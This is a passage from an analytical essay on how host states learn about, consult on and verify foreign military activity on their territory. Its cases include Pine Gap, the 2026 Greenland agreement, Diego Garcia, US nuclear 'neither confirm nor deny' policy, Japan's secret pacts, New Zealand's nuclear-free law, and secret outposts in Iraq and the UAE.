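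There is a reasonable case for approving categories of activity rather than individual tasks. Governments supervise their own intelligence agencies similarly, and no minister could approve every task at a station that works around the clock. Some functions also leave no time to ask. A missile launch warning is useful for only a few minutes, so Australia has to agree to receive such warnings in advance or do without them.

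The comparison with a government's own agencies is limited, however, because a minister has less control over what a foreign partner does with intelligence. A minister can ask an Australian agency how it used a piece of intelligence and change its rules if the answer is alarming. Once the data reaches an American command, the minister depends on what the Americans choose to report. The category may also hide the most important choice, which is how the intelligence will be used. Locating a radar transmitter is the same technical task whether the result goes into an arms-control file or to a bomber crew.

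Agreement to a general purpose should probably cover uses that the minister could have foreseen and that carry much the same risk for Australia. Such agreement is hard to extend to targeting in a war that Australia has not joined. Paul Dibb, the senior defence official responsible for Pine Gap from 1988 to 1991, has written that the base would be "by far China's most important and time-urgent nuclear target". The people of Alice Springs live about 20 kilometres away. In Cronau's imagined war between the United States and China, the cabinet's security committee meets to approve Australia's involvement when the missiles are already in flight. The scenario is speculative, but his point about timing is sound and suggests that Australia would need to settle the limits of its agreement in peacetime.

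Italy's separate approval for American combat missions is a possible model for such a limit. Australia could list the uses of Pine Gap's data that need fresh approval, but its officials would then need records of where the data went.

The Australian policy avoids the problem that Denmark had with Hansen, because knowledge shared by both main parties and dozens of officials need not be lost after an election or a death. When Marles replied to Pyne's statement in 2019, he was in opposition but had already visited Pine Gap and seen how it worked. Four years later he was the responsible minister. Most members of parliament, though, hear only the unclassified statements, which ministers word with great care.

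### The Greenland agreement of September 2026

At the start of 2026, Greenland had weaker protection than Australia claims for itself. Under the 1951 agreement, as amended in 2004, the United States had to "consult with and inform" Denmark and Greenland before making significant changes to its military operations or facilities. This required notification and consultation but not agreement, so the decision remained with Washington. Even so, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks Carte Blanche for Military Presence in Greenland* (2026), American negotiators wanted to remove any limits on their military presence. President Trump was then demanding control of the island and, according to Mediafax's *Danemarca aprobă în unanimitate acordul lui Trump privind Groenlanda* (2026), had declined to rule out force.

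The three governments signed a new agreement in New York on 22 September, supplementing the 1951 agreement. The text is in the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*. Article IV contains the rules on bases and uses the term "defense area" for a place where the United States sets up or runs a military base.

The rules differ by location. At Pituffik, formerly Thule, the United States "shall be allowed to modernize and expand its activities". It may also set up defence areas at Narsarsuaq in the south and Mestersvig in the east, on terms the parties have yet to agree. For a new defence area anywhere else, the party that sees a need for it must submit a proposal describing the location, scope, size and "types of activities", along with measures to limit any harm.

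The proposal then goes to the Permanent Committee, which the governments set up in 1991 to consult and exchange information about the American military presence. The committee is to "decide implementation details based on mutual agreement". If it cannot agree within 90 days, the matter moves up to deputy ministers and then to ministers.

This is an improvement on 1957, when Hansen saw no concrete plan. Danish and Greenlandic officials would now have a written description of a base's purpose to compare with later events. But the article does not specify how precise the description must be. "Space surveillance" and "data processing" are both types of activity, and either could be true but give the two governments little information.

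The extent of the hosts' power to refuse is also unclear. Under the clause, the United States "may establish additional defense areas in Greenland", and the parties must agree on "implementation details". An American lawyer could argue that the parties have already settled whether there will be new bases and only need to agree how to build them. A Danish lawyer could reply that a base needs a location and a size, so a party can stop it by withholding agreement on those. The Danish reading seems better, because it would be odd to refer a dispute to ministers if one side had already won it. But Article IV does not set out what happens if the ministers also disagree.

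The duty to describe activities applies to new defence areas, so the United States could install something quite different at Pituffik, an existing base, without submitting a proposal that describes it. The older duty to consult and inform presumably still applies there, since Article IV directs the parties to use the procedures of the 2004 agreement. Denmark and Greenland may therefore learn less about a change of purpose at Pituffik than about a new base.

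Article V covers unmanned installations, such as a sensor station with no permanent staff. Vesti.bg's *Край на споровете с Тръмп*, a Bulgarian report on the text, quotes Denmark and Greenland's commitment to consider requests for such installations outside the defence areas under accelerated approval procedures. The United States must therefore ask, and the hosts can refuse, but they will have less time to work out what they are approving. The shorter review matters more than it would for a staffed base, because once the installation is running, local officials will have nobody on site to question.

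Other articles give US forces wide freedom of movement. American aircraft may fly over Greenland and land anywhere in it. Under the 2004 agreement, in GovInfo's copy, the United States had to consult and inform Denmark even about a planned landing away from an airport. According to Drudge Retort's *US, Greenland, Denmark Sign Deal in Bid to End Arctic Standoff*, a list of the main terms on a news discussion site, American vessels also gain undersea access to territorial waters, subject to restrictions the parties agree on. According to the same list, the United States may raise security concerns about construction near a defence area, after which the parties jointly decide what to do, and all three promise to cooperate against espionage.

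None of the press summaries of these articles mentions a right for Danish or Greenlandic officials to inspect a defence area. The 1951 exemption from inspection for American materials presumably survives. The Americans therefore have a procedure for asking about a warehouse that a Greenlander wants to build beside their base, but Greenland's government has no obvious procedure for asking about activities inside the base.

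Greenland's parliament approved the agreement on 3 November by 16 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Denmark's also approved it, on 19 November, by 109 to none, and Boursorama's *Le Parlement danois ratifie l'accord de sécurité avec les Etats-Unis* (2026) reported that the final vote took place without debate. The agreement needed no vote in the US Congress. It becomes binding when Denmark formally notifies Washington that both parliaments have consented, which it had not yet done on the day of the Danish vote, according to Libnanews' *Greenland* (2026).

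The negotiations took place behind closed doors. In May, Greenland's government said in reply to a question that senior officials from the three countries were conducting the talks and that Greenland's parliament, Inatsisartut, was following them through its foreign and security committee (Inatsisartut, 2026). Greenlanders had far less involvement in 1951. Several parties that backed the agreement in November still wanted better follow-up and more control over whether everyone complied with it, High North News reported.

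They had some reason to worry, because the signatories were already describing the agreement differently. At the signing, Trump said it would give the United States "permanent control over security and all other needs" in Greenland, according to Mint's *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement*. The Danish prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, stressed that it respected the kingdom's sovereignty and Greenlanders' right to decide their own future. Her description is much closer to the text, but if an American commander acts on Trump's, Denmark and Greenland can object only once they notice.

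### Diego Garcia: three governments and one base

The United States runs a base on Diego Garcia, the largest of the Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean, which Britain administers. Mauritius claims the islands, which Britain separated from it in 1965, before Mauritian independence. On 22 May 2025, Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would recognise Mauritius as sovereign over the islands and let Britain keep exercising authority over Diego Garcia for 99 years. The United States would remain the base's main user.

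Under the treaty, Britain would have to inform Mauritius "expeditiously" of any armed attack on another state that came directly from the base. This is a weak form of notification because it does not require advance notice, so Mauritius could learn of an attack after it had happened. Britain would also probably not have to report intercepting signals on the island or passing target data from there to a ship elsewhere, because neither would count as an armed attack directly from the base.

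Britain has stronger rights against the United States. Under an exchange of notes from 1976, the British and American officers on the island tell each other about routine movements of ships and aircraft, the two governments consult periodically about their activities in the area, and any use of the base outside normal circumstances requires a "joint decision" by the two governments. So notification, consultation and agreement all apply to the same base, depending on what the Americans want to do. But someone has to recognise that circumstances are no longer normal, and the Americans usually have the information needed to judge that. The British government learned only in 2008 that American flights carrying secret prisoners had used the island in 2002.

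Mauritius would be one step further from the information than Britain. Britain cannot pass on what the United States has not told it, and originator control could prevent it from passing on some of what it does know. Mauritius could not easily do its own monitoring either, because the treaty lets Britain veto anything others want to build or place within 24 nautical miles of the island.

The treaty was not yet in force at the start of 2026. Britain still needed to pass legislation, and in January Trump called the handover an act of "great stupidity", although his administration had welcomed it the previous May. Until the treaty takes effect, Britain does not owe Mauritius even the late notice it promised.

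### Agreement without a way to check

A sceptic could say that all these arrangements depend on trust. A veto over new activities is useful only if the host finds out about them, and in most of these cases it finds out from the state that wants to carry them out. Denmark's 1968 veto covered overflights, but a Danish liaison officer on the ground could not see what a passing B-52 was carrying.

Trust between allies is often rational, because they have dealt with each other for decades and want many of the same things. Checking requires technical experts with security clearances, and every extra person who knows a secret might leak it. If a host insists on seeing everything, its ally may take the most useful work elsewhere. Australia receives intelligence from Pine Gap that, according to Marles, it could not obtain alone. Danish and Greenlandic officials have tended to look at American requests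 "with a lot of goodwill and a lot of openness", as the researcher Mikkel Runge Olesen told Fortune (2026), and for most of those decades Denmark got the protection it wanted.

The strength of this reply depends on the ally's incentives. An ally has a selfish reason to be honest if the damage from being caught, times the chance of it, exceeds what it gains by hiding something. The damage can be large, since a betrayed host might close the base. At Thule the chance of being caught was small, and the officials who had sent the weapons were long out of office when the story came out. The Danes' trust may have been sensible in general, but it gave the Americans little reason to be open about this secret.

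A host can therefore gain a lot from modest checks. Fifty Australians at Pine Gap cannot verify everything that happens there, but some of them run shifts, so an American official would have to hide any new kind of collection from them. This gives Australia better grounds for trust than Denmark had. Their presence is less useful for checking what happens to the data after it leaves, and Australia still relies mostly on goodwill for that.

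Trust also has to last as long as the agreement. Barsoe and Jeppesen (2026), in *Greenland welcomes US military pact but trust still shaky*, reported relief on the island after the signing, which is understandable after months of threats from an ally. But the pact has no end date, and the parties can amend it only by mutual consent (The Korea Times, *What is in the US-Greenland-Denmark security deal?*, 2026). If a later government in Nuuk wants inspectors at Narsarsuaq, and the detailed terms for that base do not already provide for them, it will have to persuade the United States.

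## Refusing to answer: neither confirm nor deny

The United States does not say where its nuclear weapons are. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5230.16* (2023) requires officials to tell members of the public who ask that US policy is to "neither confirm nor deny" the presence of nuclear weapons at any particular place. An earlier Department of Defense instruction required this answer even when the location was "thought to be known or obvious". A host state can therefore have a veto over nuclear weapons and still get no public answer about whether a visiting ship is carrying any.

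American officials settled on the policy at a State Department meeting on 2 January 1958, about six weeks after Prime Minister Hansen handed over his secret note on Greenland. The date comes from a 2010 report by a panel of academics for Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The United States was then sending nuclear weapons to more and more countries, and the officials wanted a standard public reply to foreign governments' questions about them.

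### The same answer for every ship

The official reasons for the policy were to strengthen deterrence and to protect individual ships and bases from sabotage (Kristensen 2006, *The Neither Confirm Nor Deny Policy*). An enemy who cannot tell which ships carry nuclear weapons has to plan as if any of them might.

Refusing to answer works only if every captain does it. Suppose one of ten ships carries nuclear weapons. If the other nine captains say that their ships do not, anyone can identify the tenth by its captain's silence. If all ten refuse to answer, an outsider learns nothing from asking, and the chance that any given ship is the armed one remains one in ten.

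That is why a US Navy order of February 2006 forbade personnel to reveal even that a particular ship carried no nuclear weapons. The same public order stated that the United States did not generally put such weapons on surface ships or attack submarines. Forbidding denials still makes some sense if the Navy might one day put the weapons back, because crews used to denying their presence would reveal it when they stopped. The United States is now developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, and Larsen and Wirtz (2025) write in *Neither Confirm nor Deny* that its return challenges the policy.

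Silence also suits some host governments. Several allies publicly banned nuclear weapons but wanted American warships to visit. Kristensen argues that the policy's real use was to get round such opposition, and that these governments chose to "turn a blind eye". Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, told the US Senate in 1974 that the policy let Washington "consort with foreign governments to fool their own people" (quoted in Scappatura and Tanter's 2026 study of Australian practice, *Performing Fealty in a Nuclear Alliance*).

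The military reasons may well have been sincere, since hiding a ship's weapons from an enemy also means hiding them from voters. But they do not explain why a host's leaders should be ignorant, because the policy concerns public statements and the Americans could tell an ally in private. In 1990, Kristensen and two colleagues reported that State Department sources had told them the "highest officials" of NATO countries could find out whether ships were armed, provided they did not act on the information. A prime minister who did not know whether a ship was armed may therefore not have asked.

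### Refusing, lying and not telling

An open refusal differs from not telling because the person who asked knows there is something to find out. Denmark could not ask about Project Iceworm because it did not know the missile plan existed. A harbour authority that gets no answer about a warship can still prepare for an accident or ask its government to keep the ship away.

Lying is worse than refusing to answer because it gives people a false belief to act on. If a harbour authority believes a false assurance that a ship carries no warheads, it will not prepare for a fire near one.

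A host government can mislead its parliament even when its ally has only refused to answer. An American officer declines to say what a ship is carrying. The host's foreign minister then tells parliament that the ship must be unarmed, because the ally knows about the ban and would have asked permission. Japanese ministers gave this assurance for decades.

### Japan and the meaning of "introduction"

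Notes accompanying the 1960 security treaty required the United States to hold "prior consultation" with Japan before making major changes in the deployment of its forces into the country or in their equipment. The notes did not mention nuclear weapons, but an unpublished Record of Discussion defined a major change in equipment as including "the introduction into Japan of nuclear weapons". Foreign Minister Aiichiro Fujiyama and the US ambassador, Douglas MacArthur II, initialled the record on 6 January 1960.

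Another paragraph of the Record stated that consultation would not affect "present procedures" for US warships entering Japanese ports. Under those procedures, ships gave notice of their arrival but did not reveal whether they carried nuclear weapons.

The United States and Japan never settled whether a ship "introduced" nuclear weapons if it docked in Japan and later left with the weapons still on board. The Americans thought it did not, because nobody had placed or installed the weapons on Japanese soil. Japan's defence chief told parliament during the ratification debate that such a visit would require consultation.

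Both sides had foreseen the problem. In July 1958 Japanese officials drafted a letter requiring Japan's consent even for nuclear weapons on visiting ships, but they apparently never gave it to the Americans. That September the head of the US Navy asked Ambassador MacArthur about nuclear-armed ships. MacArthur replied that the Japanese government would never raise the matter, and that it was best not to ask because the answer would clearly be no.

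According to the academics on the panel, a clear rule would have been awkward because, if Washington had to consult Japan only about ships carrying nuclear weapons, whether it consulted would reveal whether a ship carried them. Unless Washington made an exception for Japan to its policy of neither confirming nor denying, the whole Seventh Fleet would have had to stay away from Japanese ports.

The two governments could have avoided this by consulting confidentially about every visit, so that outsiders could infer nothing from a consultation. But Japanese ministers would then have known which ships carried nuclear weapons, and would have had to turn them away or knowingly break their own promise.

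In 1963 Prime Minister Hayato Ikeda told parliament that Japan would not accept visits by ships carrying nuclear warheads. American officials worried that nobody had told his government how they read the 1960 agreement. After discussions that included President Kennedy, Ambassador Edwin Reischauer explained the American reading to Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira over breakfast. Ohira did not object, and ministers went on telling parliament that port calls by nuclear-armed ships required consultation. They argued that no nuclear weapons had entered Japan, since the Americans had never asked for consultation.

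Unlike Denmark's government, Japan's remembered its secret. In January 1968, six days after the bomber crash at Thule, the diplomat Fumihiko Togo wrote a memo on the disagreement, concluding that Japan had no choice but to keep its position. Officials used the memo to brief prime ministers and foreign ministers until 1989. Each new government therefore knew about the problem but also inherited its predecessor's false statements.

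In 1974 the Japanese government studied whether to openly exempt port calls by American ships from its ban on nuclear weapons. Earlier that year, a retired American admiral, Gene LaRocque, had told Congress that ships able to carry nuclear weapons did carry them, and did not unload them before entering foreign ports. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka's government fell that December, and its successor dropped the idea. The new foreign minister, Kiichi Miyazawa, told the US ambassador that if Japan admitted a change of policy, protesters would physically block American ships from Yokosuka and Sasebo.

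When an interviewer later asked Miyazawa about the secret understanding, he said that he did not know about it and that no other answer was possible. According to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry, he did know. He could have declined to answer, which would have been honest.

By 1981 the official story was no longer convincing. Reischauer had described the American position to a newspaper, and in two polls 77 and 80 per cent of respondents did not believe the government was keeping nuclear weapons out. Its denials still let it avoid choosing between the ban and the visits.

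### The Okinawa minute

President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Eisaku Sato made a more explicit promise on 19 November 1969, when the United States was preparing to return Okinawa to Japan. Under the *Agreed Minute to Joint Communique of United States President Nixon* (1969), available in "The World and Japan" Database, the United States would remove its nuclear weapons before the handover. In a "great emergency", however, it would need to bring them back, after prior consultation, and "would anticipate a favorable response". Sato undertook to meet these requirements "without delay". The minute also named storage sites to be kept ready for use, including Kadena and Henoko.

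Japan thus kept its right to consultation but promised its answer in advance. There were to be two copies of the agreement, one in each leader's office. Ryall's *Ex-US president Nixon and Japan agreed to deny existence of secret deal* reports, from papers in Nixon's presidential library, that the two sides went beyond refusing to comment and agreed to deny that the deal existed.

The promise may have had little military value. On 9 December 1969, less than three weeks after the summit, an American official (apparently Halperin) told a Japanese diplomat that in a nuclear emergency the United States would use bombers from Guam or submarine missiles rather than take weapons to Okinawa first. Jiji Press reported the conversation in 2019, when Japan released the file.

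### What the panel concluded in 2010

After a change of government in 2009, Foreign Minister Katsuya Okada ordered his ministry to investigate. Officials searched 4,423 files, and six academics reviewed what they found. The academics distinguished secret pacts in the narrow sense, which are written down, from those in the broad sense, which are tacit. Under both definitions, the pact's content must differ in some important way from what the governments have told the public.

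The panel decided that the arrangement on port calls was a secret pact in the broad sense. Japan had never accepted the American reading of "introduction", but both governments had agreed to leave the question alone and keep the disagreement from the public. The panel called Japan's explanations dishonest and said they included lies, according to *Panel confirms Japan-U.S. secret pacts, leads to gov't policy shift* (Tanaka, 2010).

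Others read the evidence differently. The ministry's officials had found only a difference in understanding. The Japanese Communist Party (2010) objected that the panel should have treated the Record of Discussion itself as a secret agreement allowing armed ships to enter. Norris, Arkin and Burr had written in 1999 that a secret part of the treaty permitted such visits.

The panel's account fits the evidence best. An American diplomat who investigated in 1977 found no sign that the United States had tried to explain its reading to the Japanese in 1960, which counts against a written bargain. But a misunderstanding would have ended when Reischauer spoke to Ohira. The Nautilus Institute's *Japan Under the US Nuclear Umbrella* reports that US officials concluded around 1972 that Japan "tacitly" permitted armed ships in its harbours.

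The panel was more lenient about Okinawa. It wrote in its summary that the minute was "not necessarily" a secret pact because it did not go far beyond the public communiqué. It also thought the minute probably did not bind later cabinets, since Sato seems not to have passed it on. The point about later cabinets is persuasive, but it seems generous to say the minute was not necessarily a secret pact, because the public would surely have wanted to know that their prime minister had already promised to say yes.

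The panel found that important papers were missing, so parts of the story may never come out. The Japan Times' *Holes in diplomatic history* (2010) reports that a former head of the ministry's treaties bureau told parliament he had left his successor 58 documents on the nuclear agreement in five red file boxes.

Okada conceded that the government could no longer say clearly that nuclear weapons had never entered Japan. He also told parliament that in an emergency the government of the day would decide whether to let nuclear-armed ships in, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Foreign minister hints at N-weapons brought into ports in emergency* (2010). A 2022 paper on Okada's website says Tokyo still counts port calls by such ships as introducing nuclear weapons into Japan, while Washington does not. The disagreement has mattered little since 1991, when the United States decided to take tactical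 nuclear weapons off its ships.

### New Zealand decides for itself

New Zealand adopted a nuclear-free policy in 1984 and put it into law with the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*. Under section 9, the prime minister may let a foreign warship into the country's internal waters only if "satisfied" that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The prime minister must consider all the relevant information and advice available, including on New Zealand's strategic interests. Section 10 sets the same test for landings by foreign military aircraft.

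A state sending a ship or aircraft to New Zealand does not have to declare anything. Officials assess the craft's capability themselves, according to *Diplomatic Clearances for Aircraft and Vessels*, published by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, which asks for six weeks' notice. Japanese ministers treated American silence as proof that a ship was unarmed, but New Zealand does not accept silence as proof. If the other evidence leaves the prime minister unsatisfied, the ship cannot come in.

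The act does not provide for searches, and it preserves the legal immunities of foreign warships. Its ban on nuclear-powered ships is much easier to apply, because how a ship is powered is well known. That ban would also keep out the submarines due to carry the new American cruise missile, whether or not they had it on board.

Under its policy of neither confirming nor denying, the United States would not say which of its ships carried nuclear weapons. New Zealand refused to admit ships that might be carrying them, and the alliance between the two countries was in effect suspended. According to an entry on the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone Disarmament and Arms Control Act*, the law ended New Zealand's reliance on American nuclear deterrence, which had been central to its security relationship with the United States.

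The Japanese panel's point about consultation helps explain the American reaction. When a New Zealand prime minister approves a visit, everyone learns that an allied government, which may be well informed, believes the ship carries no nuclear weapons. American silence then conceals less, even though the Americans have confirmed nothing.

### "Understanding and respecting" in Australia

Australia, like New Zealand, belongs to the South Pacific nuclear-free zone. The zone's treaty forbids members to let anyone station nuclear weapons on their territory, but lets each decide whether to accept visiting ships and aircraft. Australia accepts them. The issue has become more pressing because an air base at Tindal, in the north, is getting facilities for up to six American B-52 bombers. The government expected the facilities to be ready by the end of 2026. Only some B-52s can carry nuclear weapons.

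In February 2023 a senator asked for a commitment that only the second kind would come. After a break for consultation, the head of the defence department, Greg Moriarty, read a prepared answer. He said successive governments had "understood and respected" the American policy of neither confirming nor denying.

That did not answer the question, which was what the aircraft could carry, not what they would have on board. Scappatura and Tanter point out that the United States had already told Russia, under an arms-control treaty, which B-52s were which, and that anyone can look up the visible differences. The Australian government was therefore protecting information that was no longer secret.

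Defence Minister Richard Marles seemed to go further in August 2024. When a radio interviewer asked whether Australia would know if the bombers had nuclear weapons aboard, he answered, "we will know". On 3 December 2025 Senator David Shoebridge asked officials whether this was right. Moriarty said he had "nothing to add", then said the two countries properly exchanged information about the "objectives and purposes" of their activities. When Shoebridge asked whether Australia still had a policy of "don't ask, don't tell" for visiting submarines, Moriarty repeated that Australia respected the American position.

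In April 2026, Scappatura and Tanter concluded that the government either lacks the full knowledge it claims or has it and keeps it from the public. The first seems more likely, given how far Moriarty retreated from the minister's words. In 2009, the head of the armed forces told the Senate about American ships in a joint exercise, "We do not ask."

The best defence of the Australian formula is that a host's answers can reveal secrets, just as a captain's can. If ministers announced that every bomber in peacetime was unarmed, their silence in a crisis would be alarming. But in the early 1980s Malcolm Fraser's government insisted that visiting B-52s be unarmed, and the United States publicly confirmed that they were. Scappatura and Tanter call this a unique exception to the American policy. Other hosts should therefore not expect one, but the case shows that an exception is possible.

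### Acting on probability

A host can decide whether to admit a ship without a declaration. It can estimate the probability that the ship is armed from the type of ship, its mission and the sending state's general practice. It should refuse entry if that probability, multiplied by the harm of admitting an armed ship, is greater than the harm of turning the ship away. If admitting an armed ship would do five times as much harm as turning a ship away, the host should refuse any ship it thinks is more than 20 per cent likely to be armed. The sending state's refusal to comment does not affect the calculation, because it would decline to comment whether or not the ship was armed.

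With that threshold, the host would admit every ship from the imaginary fleet in which one in ten carries nuclear weapons. After ten visits by randomly chosen ships, the chance that at least one had brought them in would be about 65 per cent. A government that tells voters it has a complete ban therefore needs a much lower threshold, which is roughly what New Zealand's word "satisfied" provides.

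The host has to base its estimate on information other than the visitor's reply. In 1986 the Australian minister Gareth Evans explained why his government was confident that B-52s passing through Darwin were unarmed. It trusted the Americans, but it also knew that aircraft did not carry weapons on low-level navigation flights. It could also see that the US Air Force was not guarding the bombers the way it always guarded nuclear weapons on the ground. This was good evidence, but a host could not gather it at a base where the visitor controlled access to the aircraft.

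Information is of little use to a government that is unwilling to refuse. After LaRocque's testimony, Japan had strong reason to think that many visiting ships carried nuclear weapons. Its leaders let them in because they wanted the alliance and feared the protests.

The host must also be able to withstand the consequences of refusing. In 1988 the Danish parliament passed a resolution that threatened to conflict with the American policy. At the Danish government's own request, Secretary of State George Shultz issued a statement warning of "extremely serious consequences" for defence cooperation, according to *The 1988 National Election*. New Zealand is far from any likely invader and could probably do without American protection more easily than Denmark or Japan. The argument from probability is sound, but in practice it is available mainly to hosts that need the visitor less than the visitor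 needs them.

This approach would be much harder to apply to software. Nuclear weapons need special guards and a ship or aircraft that can carry them, which a host can observe. A secret AI model can run on the same chips as a permitted one, so a host that refused every machine capable of running it might have to refuse most large data centres. A ship that arrives unarmed also usually stays unarmed until it leaves port, but an operator could load a different model over a cable an hour after the host gave its approval.

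## Ways of hiding a programme from its host

Methods of concealment can usefully be sorted by what the sending state tells the host, because that mostly determines how much the host knows. A government that lets in a foreign warship at least knows that the ship is in the harbour and that its captain will not discuss the weapons on board, while other hosts know far less.

A programme can stay hidden from its host in several ways. The sending state can say nothing about it, give a false account of what it is building, or describe it accurately but under a heading, such as "research", that leads the host to ask the wrong questions. Its officials may also fail to mention something because they think it is routine. These categories can overlap. At Camp Century, the US Army told Denmark about the research but not about Project Iceworm, the missile plan. In one further arrangement, the host knows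 about the programme but inspectors from other states do not.

A host seldom learns why an ally withheld something, but it can usually tell from its own files what the ally told it. Because a lie leaves different evidence from an omission, the host can also work out where it should have looked.

### Told nothing: the outposts in the Iraqi desert

On 3 March 2026, a few days into the American and Israeli war against Iran, a shepherd named Awad al-Shammari was driving across Iraq's western desert to buy groceries in the town of al-Nukhaib when he came across soldiers, helicopters and tents around a landing strip. He reported them to the regional military command. *In Iraqi desert, two Israeli outposts were kept secret for months* (Solomon and Hassan, 2026) cites three witnesses who said that a helicopter chased his pickup and fired on it until it stopped. His relatives later found his burnt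 body.

The Iraqi army sent a party to investigate the next day. Aircraft attacked it about 25 kilometres from the site, killing one soldier and wounding two. Baghdad condemned an attack by "foreign" forces and complained to the United Nations, blaming the United States, according to *WSJ report claims clandestine Israeli base in Iraq, questions remain* (Siegel-Bernstein, 2026). Israel's part became public on 9 May, when the Wall Street Journal reported that Israel had built the outpost just before the war, with American knowledge. The outpost housed special forces, air force supplies, and teams to rescue any pilots shot down, according to a Reuters summary in Dawn, *Israel built and defended a secret base in Iraq for Iran war* (2026). Israel's military has declined to comment.

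Regional security officials told Solomon and Hassan of The New York Times that Israel began preparing the outpost in late 2024 and used it during its 12-day war with Iran in June 2025. If the officials are right, Israel had been using Iraqi territory for more than a year before the shepherd drove past. Iraqi officials told the reporters about a second outpost elsewhere in the western desert, which nobody has publicly located.

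The United States was supposed to protect Iraq from intrusions like this one. The same officials said that Washington had known about the outpost since June 2025 or earlier, and former American commanders thought it inconceivable that the US military in the region had not known. One current and one former Iraqi official said that official protocol requires Washington to tell Baghdad about any activities on Iraqi soil. The Americans had also made Iraq switch off its radars during both wars to protect US aircraft, so Iraq depended on US forces to spot intruders.

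*The United States knows of Israel's secret bases in Iraq* (Shafaq News, 2026) reports that a second Iraqi unit, from the counter-terrorism forces, stopped short of the site after what officials described as an American warning. The article also cites the 2008 political agreement, under which the United States "shall not use" Iraqi territory for attacks on other countries. An American lawyer could argue that the clause restrains only the United States and that the outpost was Israel's. That may be correct, in which case the clause would not prevent US allies from using Iraqi territory for such attacks.

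### What Iraqi officials said

Iraqi officials have given accounts that cannot all be true. On 11 May the Joint Operations Command, which directs Iraq's security forces, denied that any unauthorised foreign forces were in the country and referred to a single incident in March, according to Shafaq News' *Iraq warns against politicizing “Israeli base” claims* (2026). Arab News' *Israeli forces set up a camp in the Iraqi desert* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the army's chief of staff, General Abdul-Amir Yarallah, took journalists to the site the next day and told them that a small force had stayed "no longer than 48 hours". The Interior Ministry also spoke of a 48-hour operation, in Shafaq News' *Interior Ministry denies Israeli presence in western Iraq* (2026).

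Daraj's *Secret Israeli Bases in Iraq’s Desert* (2026) collects several different accounts of the same two days from other Iraqi officials. The army commander in Karbala denied that there had been a base but said outright that the force was Israeli. Hussein Allawi, an adviser to the outgoing prime minister, said the force had landed to retrieve something that fell from the sky. A member of parliament's security committee said it had used a Saddam-era airstrip while searching for drone launch sites, and that Iraqi troops found leftover food when they arrived. FDD's Long War Journal's *Iraqi security forces and politicians react to reports of ‘secret’ Israeli base* (2026) reported that an MP from a pro-Iranian party claimed an "American-Israeli" base was still active.

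Major General Ali al-Hamdani, who commands Iraqi forces in the area, gave the account that is hardest to reconcile with the official one. He told Solomon and Hassan that Bedouin had been reporting unusual activity for weeks and that the army had suspected an Israeli presence for more than a month before the shepherd's call. He said the army decided to watch from a distance rather than approach, and asked the Americans for information but got no reply.

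Al-Hamdani is probably right about the suspicion. His account embarrasses the army he serves in, whereas, as Siegel-Bernstein pointed out, officials who knew earlier had strong reasons to deny it. It is less clear that the army suspected Israel in particular. i24NEWS's *Iraqi parliament summons security ministers over reports of alleged Israeli clandestine outpost* cites an Arabic newspaper's report that Iraqi agencies had already identified the site but thought it belonged to the US-led coalition. Solomon and Hassan's Iraqi sources also thought the country's leaders had most likely assumed the sites were American.

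The physical evidence does not show how long the Israelis stayed. The army found no trace of a long occupation, but a force that came and went with tents would leave little behind. A satellite image of 8 March appears to show a straight track in a dry lake bed, about 1.5 kilometres long, which is enough for warplanes to take off and land. If the strip dates from Saddam's time, however, the image is little evidence of when the Israelis arrived. A senior US military official confirmed to the Associated Press that they had been there, but called the place a "temporary staging area or camp". The claim about 2025 relies on anonymous officials.

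Iraq seems to have known that someone was in the desert without knowing who, until an American denial gave it the answer. General Yarallah telephoned his American counterparts after the attack on his soldiers, and they "confirmed the force is not an American force", al-Hamdani said. "So we understood it was Israeli." Only two foreign air forces were flying over Iraq in large numbers at the time, so an honest denial from one identified the other. The US Navy forbids captains to say that their ships carry no nuclear weapons for the same reason.

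### Told something false: the building at Khalifa port

In 2016 a subsidiary of COSCO, a Chinese state-owned shipping group, signed a $738 million agreement to build a container terminal at Khalifa, a commercial port about 80 kilometres north of Abu Dhabi in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to *Dire Straits*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, the deal gave the Chinese side exclusive rights to design, build and manage the terminal for 35 years. The UAE therefore left both the drawings and the building site to its tenant.

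By the spring of 2021 American intelligence agencies believed that part of the work was military. The Wall Street Journal first reported this that November, and the Taipei Times summarised its story. Satellite images showed a huge excavation, apparently for a multi-storey building, and then a cover over the site, apparently to hide it from view. President Joe Biden raised the matter with Abu Dhabi's crown prince in May and August. In late September two of his senior advisers flew to the UAE and presented the intelligence. American officials inspected the site, and construction stopped.

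CNN (2021) also reported that US intelligence had watched ships disguised as commercial vessels enter the port, and that officials recognised them as a type the Chinese military typically uses to collect signals. Nobody has published what the inspectors found in the excavation, so the building's purpose remains an American inference from its size, its cover and the disguised ships in the port.

The UAE's embassy in Washington denied ever having an "agreement, plan, talks or intention" to host a Chinese military base. In December 2021 Anwar Gargash, a diplomatic adviser to the country's leaders, confirmed that the authorities had halted construction at the port after talking to the White House. He insisted that "the facilities were not military facilities", but said it would be foolish to ignore an ally's concerns, as quoted in Middle East Eye's *UAE halts construction at Chinese port project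 near Abu Dhabi*.

In April 2023, the Washington Post reported on secret US documents leaked on Discord, a messaging platform. According to International Business Times' *Secret Construction Activity Seen At Suspected Chinese Military Site In UAE*, one document recorded that by December 2022 a wall surrounded "a PLA logistics storage site" (the PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is China's armed forces). The site had probably also been connected to municipal power and water. The documents described it as part of a Chinese plan, "Project 141", to establish at least five overseas bases and ten logistics sites by 2030.

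A senior American official said at the time that there were "no current indications" of a Chinese base under construction. Hussain's *Is US belief that UAE may ‘host PLA base’ an overestimation* reported that Emirati officials had by then said they found no evidence for the American claims, and that some analysts thought Washington was misjudging China's role in the region. The Atlantic Council's *China’s basing quest in the Gulf* noted in 2025 that no public sign of further military construction had appeared since.

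Khalifa is a case of a deceived host only if the building was military and the Emiratis believed that it was not. The leaked documents are slight evidence that it was military. US agencies wrote them for their own readers, so they at least show that the agencies believed what they told the Emiratis. The evidence that the Emiratis believed otherwise is weaker, because American officials disagreed about how much the UAE knew.

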